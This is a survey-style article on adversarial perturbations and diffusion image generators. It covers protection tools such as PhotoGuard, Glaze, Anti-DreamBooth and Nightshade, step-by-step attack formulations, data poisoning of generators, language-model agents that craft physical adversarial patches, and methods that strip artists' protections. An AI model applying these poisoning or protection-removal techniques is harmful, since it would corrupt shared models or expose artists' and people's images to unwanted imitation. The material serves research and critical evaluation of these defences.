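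For example, if one latent value is 1, the noise is 0.5 and $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.64, the denoiser's input is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. If it estimates the noise as 0.2, the squared error is 0.09.

To generate a picture from text, the model starts from random latent noise, removes a little of the estimated noise at each step, and decodes the result. This process has no input image that anyone could alter. An altered image can enter in two other ways. To edit a photograph, the model compresses it, adds some noise, and then denoises it according to the prompt. To learn a new subject, the model compresses several example pictures and is adjusted until it can denoise them well. Textual inversion adjusts only the vector of a made-up word, while DreamBooth retrains the denoiser's weights.

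### PhotoGuard: moving the compressed image

Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, introduced PhotoGuard, which has two versions. The encoder attack chooses a target, such as the latent representation of a plain grey picture, and solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left\|E(x+\delta) - z_{\text{target}}\right\|_2^2$$

where $E$ is the image encoder. In practice:

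1. Compress the target picture once to get $z_{\text{target}}$.
2. Compress the current version of the photograph and compute its squared distance from the target.
3. Backpropagate through the encoder to find how each pixel value affects that distance.
4. Move each value by 2 brightness levels in the direction that reduces the distance, and clip the total change to 16 levels.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 200 rounds.

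(The paper's pseudocode subtracts the whole accumulated change again in every round, which would exceed the budget, so the formula is the safer guide.)

The denoiser then starts from something close to a grey picture, but the prompt still steers it. Salman and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion a photograph of two men watching tennis and the prompt "two men in a wedding". After the encoder attack, the model still produced two men in wedding suits, with visible flaws and little connection to the original.

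The second version attacks the whole editing process $f$, including the prompt:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left\|f(x+\delta) - x_{\text{target}}\right\|_2^2$$

This removed the wedding suits as well. But the full gradient has to pass through every denoising step, and storing the intermediate values caused memory problems even on a 40 GB graphics processor. Salman and colleagues therefore backpropagated through only a few steps. The owner of the photograph also has to guess in advance how someone will edit it.

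The evaluation compared 60 edits of altered photographs with the same edits of the originals. FID measures how differently two sets of pictures activate a classifier network and is 0 when the sets are identical. SSIM measures how similar two pictures are in structure and is 1 when they are identical.

| Change to the photograph | FID | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise within the same budget | 82.6 | 0.75 |
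| Encoder attack | 130.6 | 0.58 |
| Attack on the whole process | 167.6 | 0.50 |

FID scores are high with so few pictures. Random noise scored 82.6, although Salman and colleagues describe those edits as almost identical to the originals, so only the differences between rows are very informative. Salman and colleagues also picked a random seed that gave a realistic edit of each original and reused it for the altered version. Reusing the seed isolates the effect of the attack, but someone whose edit failed could try another seed.

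### AdvDM: raising the denoising error

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Example Does Good*, wanted to stop a model from learning a painter's style. Their method, AdvDM, needs no target picture. It takes the loss that trained the denoiser and makes it as large as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\right\|_2^2, \qquad z_0 = E(x+\delta)$$

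The average covers every time step and every possible noise pattern, so nobody can compute it exactly. AdvDM draws one time step and one noise pattern at random, computes the gradient for that case, moves each pixel by one brightness level, and draws again. After 40 rounds the random errors have partly cancelled.

Liang and colleagues derive this loss from the aim of making the altered picture improbable under the model. However, the training loss is only an upper bound on the negative logarithm of that probability. Raising an upper bound does not necessarily raise the quantity it bounds, so the case for AdvDM depends on its results.

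In one experiment, they ran textual inversion on groups of five aeroplane photographs and generated 1,000 pictures with the learned words. Precision in the table is roughly the share of generated pictures that resemble the examples.

| Budget, in brightness levels | FID | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 54.0 | 65.9% |
| 2 | 54.5 | 29.5% |
| 4 | 116.8 | 9.0% |
| 8 | 186.1 | 3.7% |
| 16 | 217.1 | 1.5% |
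| 32 | 240.3 | 0.1% |

At a budget of 2 levels, precision fell by more than half while FID hardly changed, so whether the attack seems to work at that budget depends on the measure. More rounds made the attack stronger but much slower. Ten rounds took 1.8 seconds per picture and gave an FID of 122.9, 40 rounds took 6.3 seconds and gave 186.1, and 1,000 rounds took almost three minutes and gave 211.9.

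DreamBooth poses a further difficulty because its training changes the denoiser's weights. The survey by Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), *Protective Perturbations against Unauthorized Data Usage in Diffusion-based Image Generation*, describes Anti-DreamBooth, which alternates between training a surrogate model and updating the perturbation against it. Adversarial training alternates in the same way, but its goal is a better model rather than a more harmful picture.

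### Mist: both losses together

Liang and Wu (2023), in *Mist*, added the two kinds of loss:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\,w\left\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\right\|_2^2 - \left\|E(y) - E(x+\delta)\right\|_2\right]$$

Here $y$ is the target picture and $w$ balances the two terms. They used a budget of 17 levels and 100 steps of one level each. The table shows how well two methods then learned from Van Gogh's paintings, with FID first and precision second.

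| Loss | Textual inversion | DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 237.6, 90% | 274.4, 88% |
| Encoder only | 419.4, 4% | 392.9, 26% |
| Denoiser only | 465.8, 2% | 376.2, 38% |
| Both, $w$ = 1,000 | 454.4, 2% | 429.4, 4% |
| Both, $w$ = 10,000 (default) | 371.1, 22% | 444.9, 10% |

The denoiser loss alone did best against textual inversion, which keeps the denoiser weights that the attack used to compute its gradient. The encoder loss did better against DreamBooth, which changes those weights but usually does not change the encoder. Combining the losses covers both cases, though the smaller loss weight $w$ gave a better compromise than the default. Each result rests on only 50 generated pictures, and the scores do not change consistently with $w$.

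The target picture also affects the strength of the attack. With the encoder loss against DreamBooth, a plain black target gave an FID of 325.6, while a photograph of a building's structure gave 497.5. Liang and Wu recommend targets with high contrast and sharp edges.

### What these attacks keep from FGSM and PGD

AdvDM's update is the formula of 2014 with a new loss in it:

$$x_{i+1} = \text{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\left(x_i + \alpha\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x \left\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\right\|_2^2\right)\right)$$

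The sign comes from the fast gradient sign method, and the repeated small steps and clipping come from its iterative successors. (AdvDM's pseudocode leaves out the clipping, but 40 steps of one level could not stay within the stated budget of 8 without it.) The other attacks change what the loss compares and how far back the gradient has to travel:

| | PGD on a classifier | PhotoGuard, encoder | PhotoGuard, whole process | AdvDM |
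|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loss compares | Class scores with the correct label | The compressed photograph with a compressed target | The edited photograph with a target picture | The estimated noise with the real noise |
| The attack | Raises it | Lowers it | Lowers it | Raises it |
| Step for each pixel value | Fixed size, direction from the gradient's sign | Same | Same | Same |
| Budget | Often 8/255 | 16/255 | 16/255 | 8/255 |
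| The gradient passes through | The classifier | The encoder | The encoder, some denoising steps and the decoder | The encoder and one denoising step |

Attacks on image generators average over random draws, much as expectation over transformation averages over camera angles and lighting. Unlike a classifier, a generator has no right answer for an attack to change. PhotoGuard and Mist therefore choose an arbitrary target, while AdvDM uses the model's own training loss as its objective. Neither approach defines how bad an edit must look for the attack to succeed, so most of these papers report average distances between sets of images instead of success rates.

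### Is the encoder or the denoiser weaker?

AdvDM's loss measures the denoiser's error, but the damage may happen earlier, in the encoder. Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation*, found three signs of this. When an attack changes the pixels slightly, the latent representation can change up to about ten times as much, after adjusting for scale. If the altered picture is encoded and decoded without denoising, the result already shows the same blur or coloured patterns as the spoiled edit. When they skipped the encoder and altered the latent representation itself, with a limit nearly ten times the usual one for pixels, the denoiser still estimated the noise reasonably well.

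The denoiser might be hard to fool because noise can hide a small perturbation. If the noise at some time step has a typical size of 0.5, a perturbation of 0.06 disappears in it, but one that the encoder has enlarged to 0.6 does not. Two of the methods that Peng and colleagues survey are consistent with this, since their designers found that a perturbation has more effect at the early time steps, where there is less noise.

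If the encoder is the weak point, most of the work in AdvDM's gradient is unnecessary. By the chain rule, that gradient is a product of three factors:

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} \ \propto\ \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\,e \cdot J_{\text{denoiser}} \cdot J_{\text{encoder}}\right]$$

Here $e$ is the error in the estimated noise, $J_{\text{denoiser}}$ holds the slopes of that estimate with respect to the noisy latent values, and $J_{\text{encoder}}$ holds the slopes of those values with respect to the pixels. Computing $J_{\text{denoiser}}$ requires backpropagation through the denoiser. Xue and colleagues dropped this factor, which halved memory use and doubled the speed without weakening the protection. They also found that lowering the denoising error blurs edits, which spoils them much as raising the error does. This suggests that both methods work mainly by pushing the latent representation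 away from its proper place, not by changing the denoiser's error.

The most direct test compares latent models with diffusion models that work on pixels and have no encoder. Xue and Chen (2024), in *Pixel is a Barrier*, ran the same kind of PGD attack on both and measured the FID of the edited pictures:

| Model | Works on | No attack | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Latents | 44 | 178 | 225 |
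| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Latents | 45 | 179 | 226 |
| DiT-256 | Latents | 131 | 186 | 220 |
| Guided Diffusion | Pixels | 109 | 110 | 110 |
| DeepFloyd IF, first stage | Pixels | 186 | 188 | 188 |
| DeepFloyd IF, second stage | Pixels | 85 | 82 | 86 |

The encoder is the most likely explanation for this contrast. The contrast is weaker evidence that pixel-based models are robust, because many defences before 2018 also appeared to withstand attacks, and the gradient of a random, many-step process is hard to use. Xue and Chen also failed when they attacked the editing process from end to end, but a stronger attack may still work.

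DiT-256 is a diffusion transformer, which keeps the encoder but replaces the usual convolutional denoiser with a transformer. The attack still damaged its edits, as expected if the encoder is the weak point. At the larger budget, its FID rose by 89 points, compared with 181 for Stable Diffusion. This does not show that transformers are more resistant, because DiT-256 had a much worse FID before the attack and was tested on different images.

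All these attacks need the model's weights. *MIRAGE* (2026) points out that people can reach most of the strongest image editors only through an API that returns pictures but no gradients. An image's owner then has to compute the perturbation on an open encoder and hope that it transfers. The high transfer rates against models such as GPT-5 give little reason to expect that it will, because those attacks exploited encoders that place pictures with similar meanings close together. A generator's encoder learns to preserve detail, and the encoders of two generators may have less in common. Results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 are therefore weak evidence of how a current commercial editor would respond.

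### Training a robust encoder

Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019), in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, tried to strengthen the encoder in ordinary VAEs by encouraging each latent number to capture a separate property of the picture. This made the rebuilt pictures worse, but VAEs with several layers of latent numbers recovered much of the quality.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, applied adversarial training to Stable Diffusion's encoder. In outline, the new encoder $E'$ solves

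$$\min_{E'}\ \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} R\left(D(E'(x+\delta)),\,x\right) + \alpha\left\|E'(x) - E(x)\right\|_2^2\right]$$

where $R$ measures how far the rebuilt picture is from the clean original. PGD with a budget of 8/255 finds the change that spoils the reconstruction most, and training teaches the encoder to undo it. The last term keeps the new latent representations close to the old ones, so that the existing denoiser and decoder still work with them. Training took only 5,000 steps on 100,000 pictures.

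They then edited 100 pictures, each with and without a protective perturbation, and compared the results. The tool Glaze makes an artist's style harder to copy.

| Protection | FID, original encoder | FID, robust encoder |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 221.1 | 68.4 |
| Mist | 146.1 | 60.5 |
| Glaze | 86.4 | 57.3 |

A lower figure means that the protection had less effect. The robust encoder therefore works well for someone who wants to edit a protected photograph. But the test measures only how well the encoder neutralises existing protection tools, and an owner who computed the perturbation against the new encoder might protect the photograph better.

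This encoder rebuilt clean images slightly better than the original encoder by most measures, whereas robust classifiers usually lose accuracy on clean images. On one standard test set, FID improved from 8.8 to 7.9, although LPIPS, the perceptual distance, got worse by 0.01. The comparison did not include an encoder given the same extra training on unaltered images, so the extra training may account for some of the gain. Without the term that ties the new encoder to the original, FID worsened to 15.5.

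An easier way around the protection is to process the picture before editing it. *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* (2023) reports that ordinary JPEG compression is enough to undo PhotoGuard's encoder attack.

### Does the patch idea carry over?

Editors that repaint part of a picture come closest to the setting of an adversarial patch. The user supplies a mask that marks which pixels to keep, and the model generates the rest. In the wedding example, Salman and colleagues' mask kept only the two men's heads. The pixels that the editor replaces may have little influence on the result, so most of the protection probably has to come from the pixels it keeps, which can cover a small area.

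That makes the effective change local, but it is not a patch in the 2017 sense, because no value may change by more than 16 levels. An unrestricted patch would be stronger for its size, and there is no obvious reason it could not move a latent representation. But it is poorly suited to protecting a holiday photograph from editing, because the owner wants to share the picture without a bright square in it, and anyone editing it could mask the square and have the model paint over it. Someone attacking another person's editing system would face neither problem.

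### Changing the prompt

An attacker can also target the text encoder. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixel brightness can, so the attacker has to swap or add whole words or characters and test the result. Li, Min and colleagues (2025) did this with four open video-generation models in *T2VAttack*. One version of the attack replaces the most influential words with synonyms, and the other inserts extra words. The new prompt must keep a minimum similarity to the original.

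Generated videos also have no correct label, so the researchers defined two kinds of error. One is a drop in the similarity between the video and the original prompt, as measured by a network trained to match videos with text. The other is a loss of movement, with a completely still video as the extreme case. Changing a single word often caused serious damage, and finding the change took a few dozen queries. Deleting unimportant words or changing the word order had little effect.

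Attacking the text encoder alone had a limited effect on the finished video, whereas changing the encoder's output is usually enough for attacks on image generators. The similarity limit is also a weaker guarantee than a pixel budget, because a synonym can change the meaning of a short prompt, and a video that matches the new wording is then not a model error.

### Generators as makers of attacks

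Image generators can also produce adversarial images for other models. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, count 18 papers that use diffusion models to attack image classifiers. Some of the attacks search the generator's latent space instead of the pixels, some steer each denoising step with the classifier's gradient, and some use an unmodified generator and change only the prompt.

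In an attack called NDDA, the attacker asks a generator such as Stable Diffusion or Midjourney for a stop sign without some of its defining properties, for example a "blue square stop sign". A detector still reports a stop sign in some of the resulting images, although people would not see one. The attacker needs no gradients or optimisation and can simply generate images until one works. The attack also fits the idea that networks rely on patterns people do not use, since the generator may reproduce those patterns even when the shape and colour are wrong.

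In *MAGIC*, a paper from early 2026, Xing, Chung and colleagues tested how well such patches work when placed in a scene. On a plain black background, the detector YOLOv5 mistook about 37% of them for stop signs. In three street scenes, only 12% to 17% still worked. One patch scored 0.80 for "stop sign" in one scene and went undetected in another. For small patches, success depended heavily on placement. Some patches worked in places where no stop sign would be, such as the middle of the sky.

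To address this, they divide the work among three agents built on a multimodal language model. The first writes a prompt for the generator, the second looks at a photograph of the scene and chooses a plausible place and size for the patch, and the third runs the detector and judges whether the patch looks natural there. If either check fails, the third agent rewrites the instructions and the cycle repeats. Unlike PatchAttack, which was limited to a fixed dictionary of textures, this search can use any picture that a generator can produce, but the result also has to look natural to a simulated human observer.

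## 2023–2026: adversarial changes as protection for artists and photographs

Artists who add a protective perturbation to a picture have to publish it before they know which model it must fool. Anyone who wants to copy their style can then choose the generator, the training method and the image processing, including tools that did not exist when the picture went online. This puts artists at a disadvantage compared with someone attacking a classifier, who can study the finished model before designing an image to fool it.

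Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues note in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need…* (2026) that the owner has only one chance to protect an image, because nothing can secure a copy once someone has removed its perturbation. Hönig, Rando and colleagues note in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) that an internet archive may keep the old version of a picture even after the artist uploads a better-protected one.

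### Glaze: disguising a style

In September 2022, professional artists contacted computer scientists at the University of Chicago about people who were training Stable Diffusion on as few as 20 works by one artist to generate new pictures in that artist's style. Shan, Cryan and colleagues describe the resulting tool in *Glaze* (2023). They released it as a free application in March 2023.

PhotoGuard can protect a photograph by moving its compressed form towards that of a plain grey picture. Shan and colleagues argue that this wastes much of the allowed change, because it also shifts features the artist does not need to hide, such as objects and their positions. Suppose a painting is described by two numbers, 5 for content and 2 for style, and the perturbation can move it a distance of 2. Moving it towards a grey picture at (0, 0) gives about (3.1, 1.3), which changes the style by only 0.7.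 Moving it towards a copy with the same content in another style, at (5, 6), gives (5, 4), which changes only the style, by the full 2.

Glaze therefore makes such a copy and uses it as the target:

1. Choose a target style $T$ at random from styles that are moderately far from the artist's own.
2. Use an image generator to repaint the artwork $x$ in that style while keeping its content. The result is $\Omega(x, T)$.
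3. Adjust the pixels of the original for 500 steps to solve

$$\min_{\delta}\ \left\|\Phi(x+\delta) - \Phi(\Omega(x,T))\right\|_2^2 + \alpha \cdot \max\left(\text{LPIPS}(\delta) - p,\ 0\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the generator's image encoder. The second term adds a penalty only if the visible change, measured by the perceptual distance LPIPS, exceeds the budget $p$. Processing one picture takes about a minute on a graphics card, or seven on an ordinary processor.

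Shan and colleagues trained generators on protected works and asked artists whether the protection had succeeded. Artists could judge it successful if the generators' imitations had the wrong style or were of poor quality.

| Situation | Artists who rated the protection successful |
|---|---|
| No protection | 4.6% |
| Glaze at its normal strength | 93.3% |
| Only a quarter of the artist's works protected | 87.2% |
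| Imitation by a commercial service, scenario.gg | about 92% |
| After noise or compression, followed by image restoration | at least 85.3% |

In a survey of 1,156 artists, more than 92% were willing to post works altered at the normal strength. About a third would accept a perturbation four times as strong, which is clearly visible.

### Anti-DreamBooth: disguising a face

With a few photographs of a real person, someone can use DreamBooth to make fake pictures of them. A perturbation against DreamBooth has to spoil a model that does not exist yet, because the misuser will train that model on the perturbed photographs. Van Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, imitate this training while they compute the perturbation:

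1. Copy a surrogate generator and train the copy on clean photographs of the person.
2. Use PGD to alter the photographs that the person will publish, so that the copy's denoising error rises.
3. Train the surrogate itself on the altered photographs, as a misuser would, and repeat.

For each of 50 people, Van Le and colleagues trained one model on clean photographs and one on protected ones. They generated six pictures with each and showed them to 40 participants. On average, participants counted 4.72 good-quality pictures out of six without protection and 0.42 with it. The number showing the right person fell from 3.70 to 1.16.

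Those results assume that the misuser has only protected photographs and does not alter them. The next table shows the results when the misuser also has unprotected photographs or alters the protected ones. A face-recognition network measures the similarity between the generated face and the real one.

| Four training photographs | Similarity | Pictures with no detectable face |
|---|---|---|
| All protected | 0.33 | 63% |
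| Three protected, one clean | 0.43 | 50% |
| Two protected, two clean | 0.53 | 29% |
| One protected, three clean | 0.61 | 8% |
| All clean | 0.63 | 7% |
| All protected, then compressed as JPEGs | 0.49–0.59 | 8–19% |

Van Le and colleagues call the method still effective with two clean photographs, but the drop in similarity is then only a third of the original. They also conclude that compression weakens the method only slightly, because the generated pictures still scored badly for image quality. But they did not train a model on compressed clean photographs for comparison, so the compression itself may have lowered the quality. Similarity matters more to someone who fears fake pictures, and compression restored most of it.

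### Nightshade: corrupting a concept

Glaze and Anti-DreamBooth are meant to spoil a model that one person trains on a handful of mostly protected pictures, while Nightshade targets the general model that everyone uses. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes the method as data poisoning, which means planting examples in the training data to teach the model something false. Unlike FGSM, which alters an image to mislead a finished classifier, poisoning changes the model's weights, so the generator gets ordinary prompts wrong even when nobody gives it an altered image.

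Poisoning a model trained on hundreds of millions of pictures does not require millions of altered ones, because most concepts appear in only a small share of the data. In a dataset of 600 million captioned pictures, Shan and colleagues found that over 92% of the nouns in the captions each appeared with fewer than 240,000 pictures.

To make a generator draw cats when someone asks for a dog, Nightshade starts with a real photograph of a dog and a caption that clearly describes one. It generates a typical picture of a cat, then alters the dog photograph until its features match those of the cat picture, while penalizing visible changes as Glaze does. The photograph still looks like a dog to a person and the caption is correct, so neither a human check nor a simple comparison of picture and caption reveals the alteration.

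Shan and colleagues further trained three existing generators, including Stable Diffusion XL, on 100,000 pictures. About 100 poisoned pictures were enough to make a generator draw the wrong concept, and with 200 the success rate was above 84%. Merely pairing pictures with wrong captions required 750 to 1,000 pictures. In a separate study, 185 participants judged how well the generated pictures matched the prompts. The damage spread to related words, so poisoning "fantasy art" also affected "dragon".

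The figure of 100 depends on the size of the update. In a smaller model trained from scratch, Nightshade needed poisoned pictures equal to about 2% of the concept's clean pictures. The large generators originally learned each concept from an average of 986,000 related pictures. If the same ratio held for a new model trained on that much data, poisoning one concept would take about 20,000 pictures.

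### Tests by people trying to copy the art

Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze, Anti-DreamBooth and Mist. They trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected works by each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, and separately on the same artists' unprotected works. They then showed people one picture from each version and asked which was better, or closer to the artist's style. If the protection had no effect, people would choose the picture based on protected art 50% of the time.

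For Glaze, the figure was 30% before anyone tried to remove the protection, while Glaze's original results imply at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues attribute the gap to small differences between the original training program and the widely available one they used. Artists cannot control which program an imitator uses.

They then tried four methods of getting around the protections, three of which only process the pictures before training. The best method raised the median to at least 40% for every tool. It worked about equally well for historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%), so the generator's earlier training on famous painters does not explain the result.

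For each picture, Hönig and colleagues picked the best of four imitations based on protected art, and it beat the imitation based on unprotected art. This comparison favours the forger, because the best of four attempts would usually beat a single attempt even if all five were equally good on average. But a real forger can also make several attempts and keep the best.

Hönig and colleagues used online workers as judges, whereas Glaze's makers had asked artists. Most artists whom Hönig's team approached did not want to take part in a study of the tools' weaknesses. Artists might notice differences that other people miss, though people who buy imitations may not be artists either. Protection varied widely between artists, and the tools gave them no way to check how well it worked on their own style.

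Glaze's makers responded with version 2.1, which targets the methods in the study. The update adds no protection to pictures that artists had already published with older versions.

### Detecting and removing perturbations

Anyone can run the protection tools, so Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, made their own protected pictures and trained a network to recognise the perturbations. The network detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged no clean ones. At that rate, artists would have to publish about 500,000 Nightshade pictures for 100 to get past the detector.

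LightShed can also estimate the perturbation and remove it. A developer could then clean a detected picture and train on it instead of discarding it as the artist wanted.

General image generators that edit a picture according to a text instruction can remove protection without a specialised network. Pleimling and colleagues tested such generators against six kinds of protection, including Mist but not Glaze or Nightshade. UnGANable, which stops an older type of generator from manipulating faces, had protected every face in their test set. After Stable Diffusion 3 cleaned the pictures, the older generator reproduced the right person in 77.8% of cases. SIREN marks pictures so that their owner can show that someone trained a model on them. Cleaning with a generator called FLUX reduced SIREN's detection rate from 100% to 1.6%.

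Pleimling and colleagues trained a generator on 19 Van Gogh paintings protected with Mist and had CLIP identify the style of the new pictures. Van Gogh was among CLIP's top three answers for 1.3% of pictures without cleaning and 74.6% with it, but he was the first answer for only 4.1%. They did not include a model trained on unprotected paintings in the comparison, so it is unclear how much of the style came back.

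In a second test, with photographs of cats, Pleimling and colleagues found that LightShed did not remove Mist effectively. People preferred pictures from unprotected photographs to pictures from LightShed-cleaned ones in over 85% of comparisons. However, they showed no significant preference for pictures from unprotected photographs over those from uncleaned, Mist-protected ones. Either Mist had little effect on this task, or the study, with 15 participants, was too small to show one. People also found the cats more convincing when the photographs had been cleaned with GPT-4o than when they had never been protected. Since people were judging whether a picture showed a good cat, this result is weak evidence of whether GPT-4o would preserve a particular painter's style.

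Pleimling and colleagues also tried to design protections that would survive their own cleaning method. They computed new perturbations for 17 faces from which they had removed UnGANable's perturbation, running a denoising generator after every step so that the next step could adjust to it. Only three of the 17 faces stayed protected. The same approach also failed with SIREN, whose detection rate fell from 99% to zero after cleaning.

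A lasting perturbation may still be possible. With the generator included, UnGANable's search stopped improving almost at once, perhaps because the search was poor. The 2018 tests of classifier defences showed that weak attacks often make a model look robust. Here the image's owner plays the attacker's role, so a better search might find a perturbation that survives this generator, but it would still have to survive others.

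### Why removal is easier than protection

Diffusion models did poorly at purifying images for classifiers because attackers could design perturbations to survive the purification. They can still work against artists who protect their pictures, because the perturbation is already fixed when someone purifies the picture.

The owner also has to keep the picture looking right, whereas the person removing the perturbation only needs something good enough to train on. In the Van Gogh test, the cleaned paintings were far more useful for imitating the style than the protected ones, even though their structural similarity to the originals was 0.43, compared with 0.81 for the protected paintings.

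A protection has to withstand every method that someone might try. If it has an 80% chance of withstanding each of four methods, and the outcomes are independent, it has only a 41% chance of withstanding all four. Publishing a tool helps artists, but it also gives other people unlimited examples to study. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) infers from LightShed's success that existing tools use a small and fairly regular subset of the possible changes, which makes their perturbations easier to recognise.

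Better generators can make the problem worse, because they learn from clean pictures what a picture normally looks like. Against the same protected faces, Stable Diffusion 1.5 succeeded in 63% of cases and the newer Stable Diffusion 3 in 78%. GPT-4o then recovered very few of the remaining faces, so a more capable generator does not always make much difference.

### Newer schemes and their conditions

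GuardDoor avoids some of these problems by putting the protection inside the generator. The provider builds a protective response into its own image encoder, according to the survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026). The provider could update that encoder, which an artist cannot do with published pictures. But GuardDoor requires a provider that controls the encoder and agrees to cooperate, so it cannot stop someone who runs an open model with an ordinary encoder on their own computer.

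Other schemes still alter the picture but are designed to survive ordinary handling. DCT-Shield, which the same survey describes, places the perturbation in the frequency components used by JPEG files to help it survive compression. *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* (2026) focuses on changes of scale. Protection for online pictures must survive at least these two changes, because websites often resize and compress uploads.

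*Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) uses one perturbation for all pictures, so the owner does not need to compute a new one for each picture. The paper reports that a perturbation made with Stable Diffusion 1.5 also protected pictures from editing by the newer Stable Diffusion 3, which has a different architecture. However, a pattern shared by every protected picture may be easier to detect.

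In November 2026, *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* presented PDM, in which a diffusion process learns to imitate a 100-step PGD attack. PDM protected faces and artworks better than nine earlier methods, without optimising on each picture. Its score on FSS, a face measure where lower is better, was less than half that of the strongest competitor. The paper also tests PDM on pictures that an attacker has purified before training, but these tests can't cover purification methods developed later, which a published picture must also withstand.

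### Do the tools deter anyone?

Glaze's makers wrote in their 2023 paper that future methods might defeat the tool and expose pictures it had protected. They offered it as help for artists while legal and regulatory efforts continued. In Scientific American, Ben Zhao, one of Glaze's makers, calls digital security "a cat-and-mouse game", and Gautam Kamath, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, says that such tools are not future-proof.

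According to DailyAI, Nightshade's team wants the tool to "increase the cost of training on unlicensed data", so that paying for licences becomes a realistic alternative. In the University of Chicago's *Fighting Back Against AI Piracy*, Zhao says the tool is meant to give "a little bit of teeth to copyright".

This argument could hold even if removal works, because a company that collects billions of pictures would have to screen all of them to find the few that carry a perturbation. The argument is weaker for Glaze. A forger may need only about 20 pictures by one artist, and Hönig and colleagues showed that processing them with existing tools takes little effort.

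To test the argument, researchers would need to know what screening costs compared with licences, and whether developers exclude protected pictures or buy more licences as the tools spread. For Glaze, they could check whether people share models that imitate its users less often than models that imitate similar artists who do not use it.

The removal experiments measured none of this. The nearest evidence comes from the original tests on commercial services, in which Scenario.gg failed to imitate artists protected by Glaze and Anti-DreamBooth disrupted a service called Astria. These results show that the tools could hinder services in 2023, but not that either company changed its practices or paid for licences. According to the University of Cambridge, people had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade almost nine million times by 2025, which is evidence of demand among artists but not of any effect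 on developers.

Hönig and colleagues warn that weak protection can do harm if it persuades artists to publish work they would otherwise have kept offline. In the Glaze survey, 53% of the artists who post their work online expected to remove some of it or post less, and more than half of those thought this would significantly affect their careers. Artists who would publish anyway risk little by using Glaze beyond a small loss of image quality, but those who publish only because of Glaze depend on a protection that others may be able to remove.
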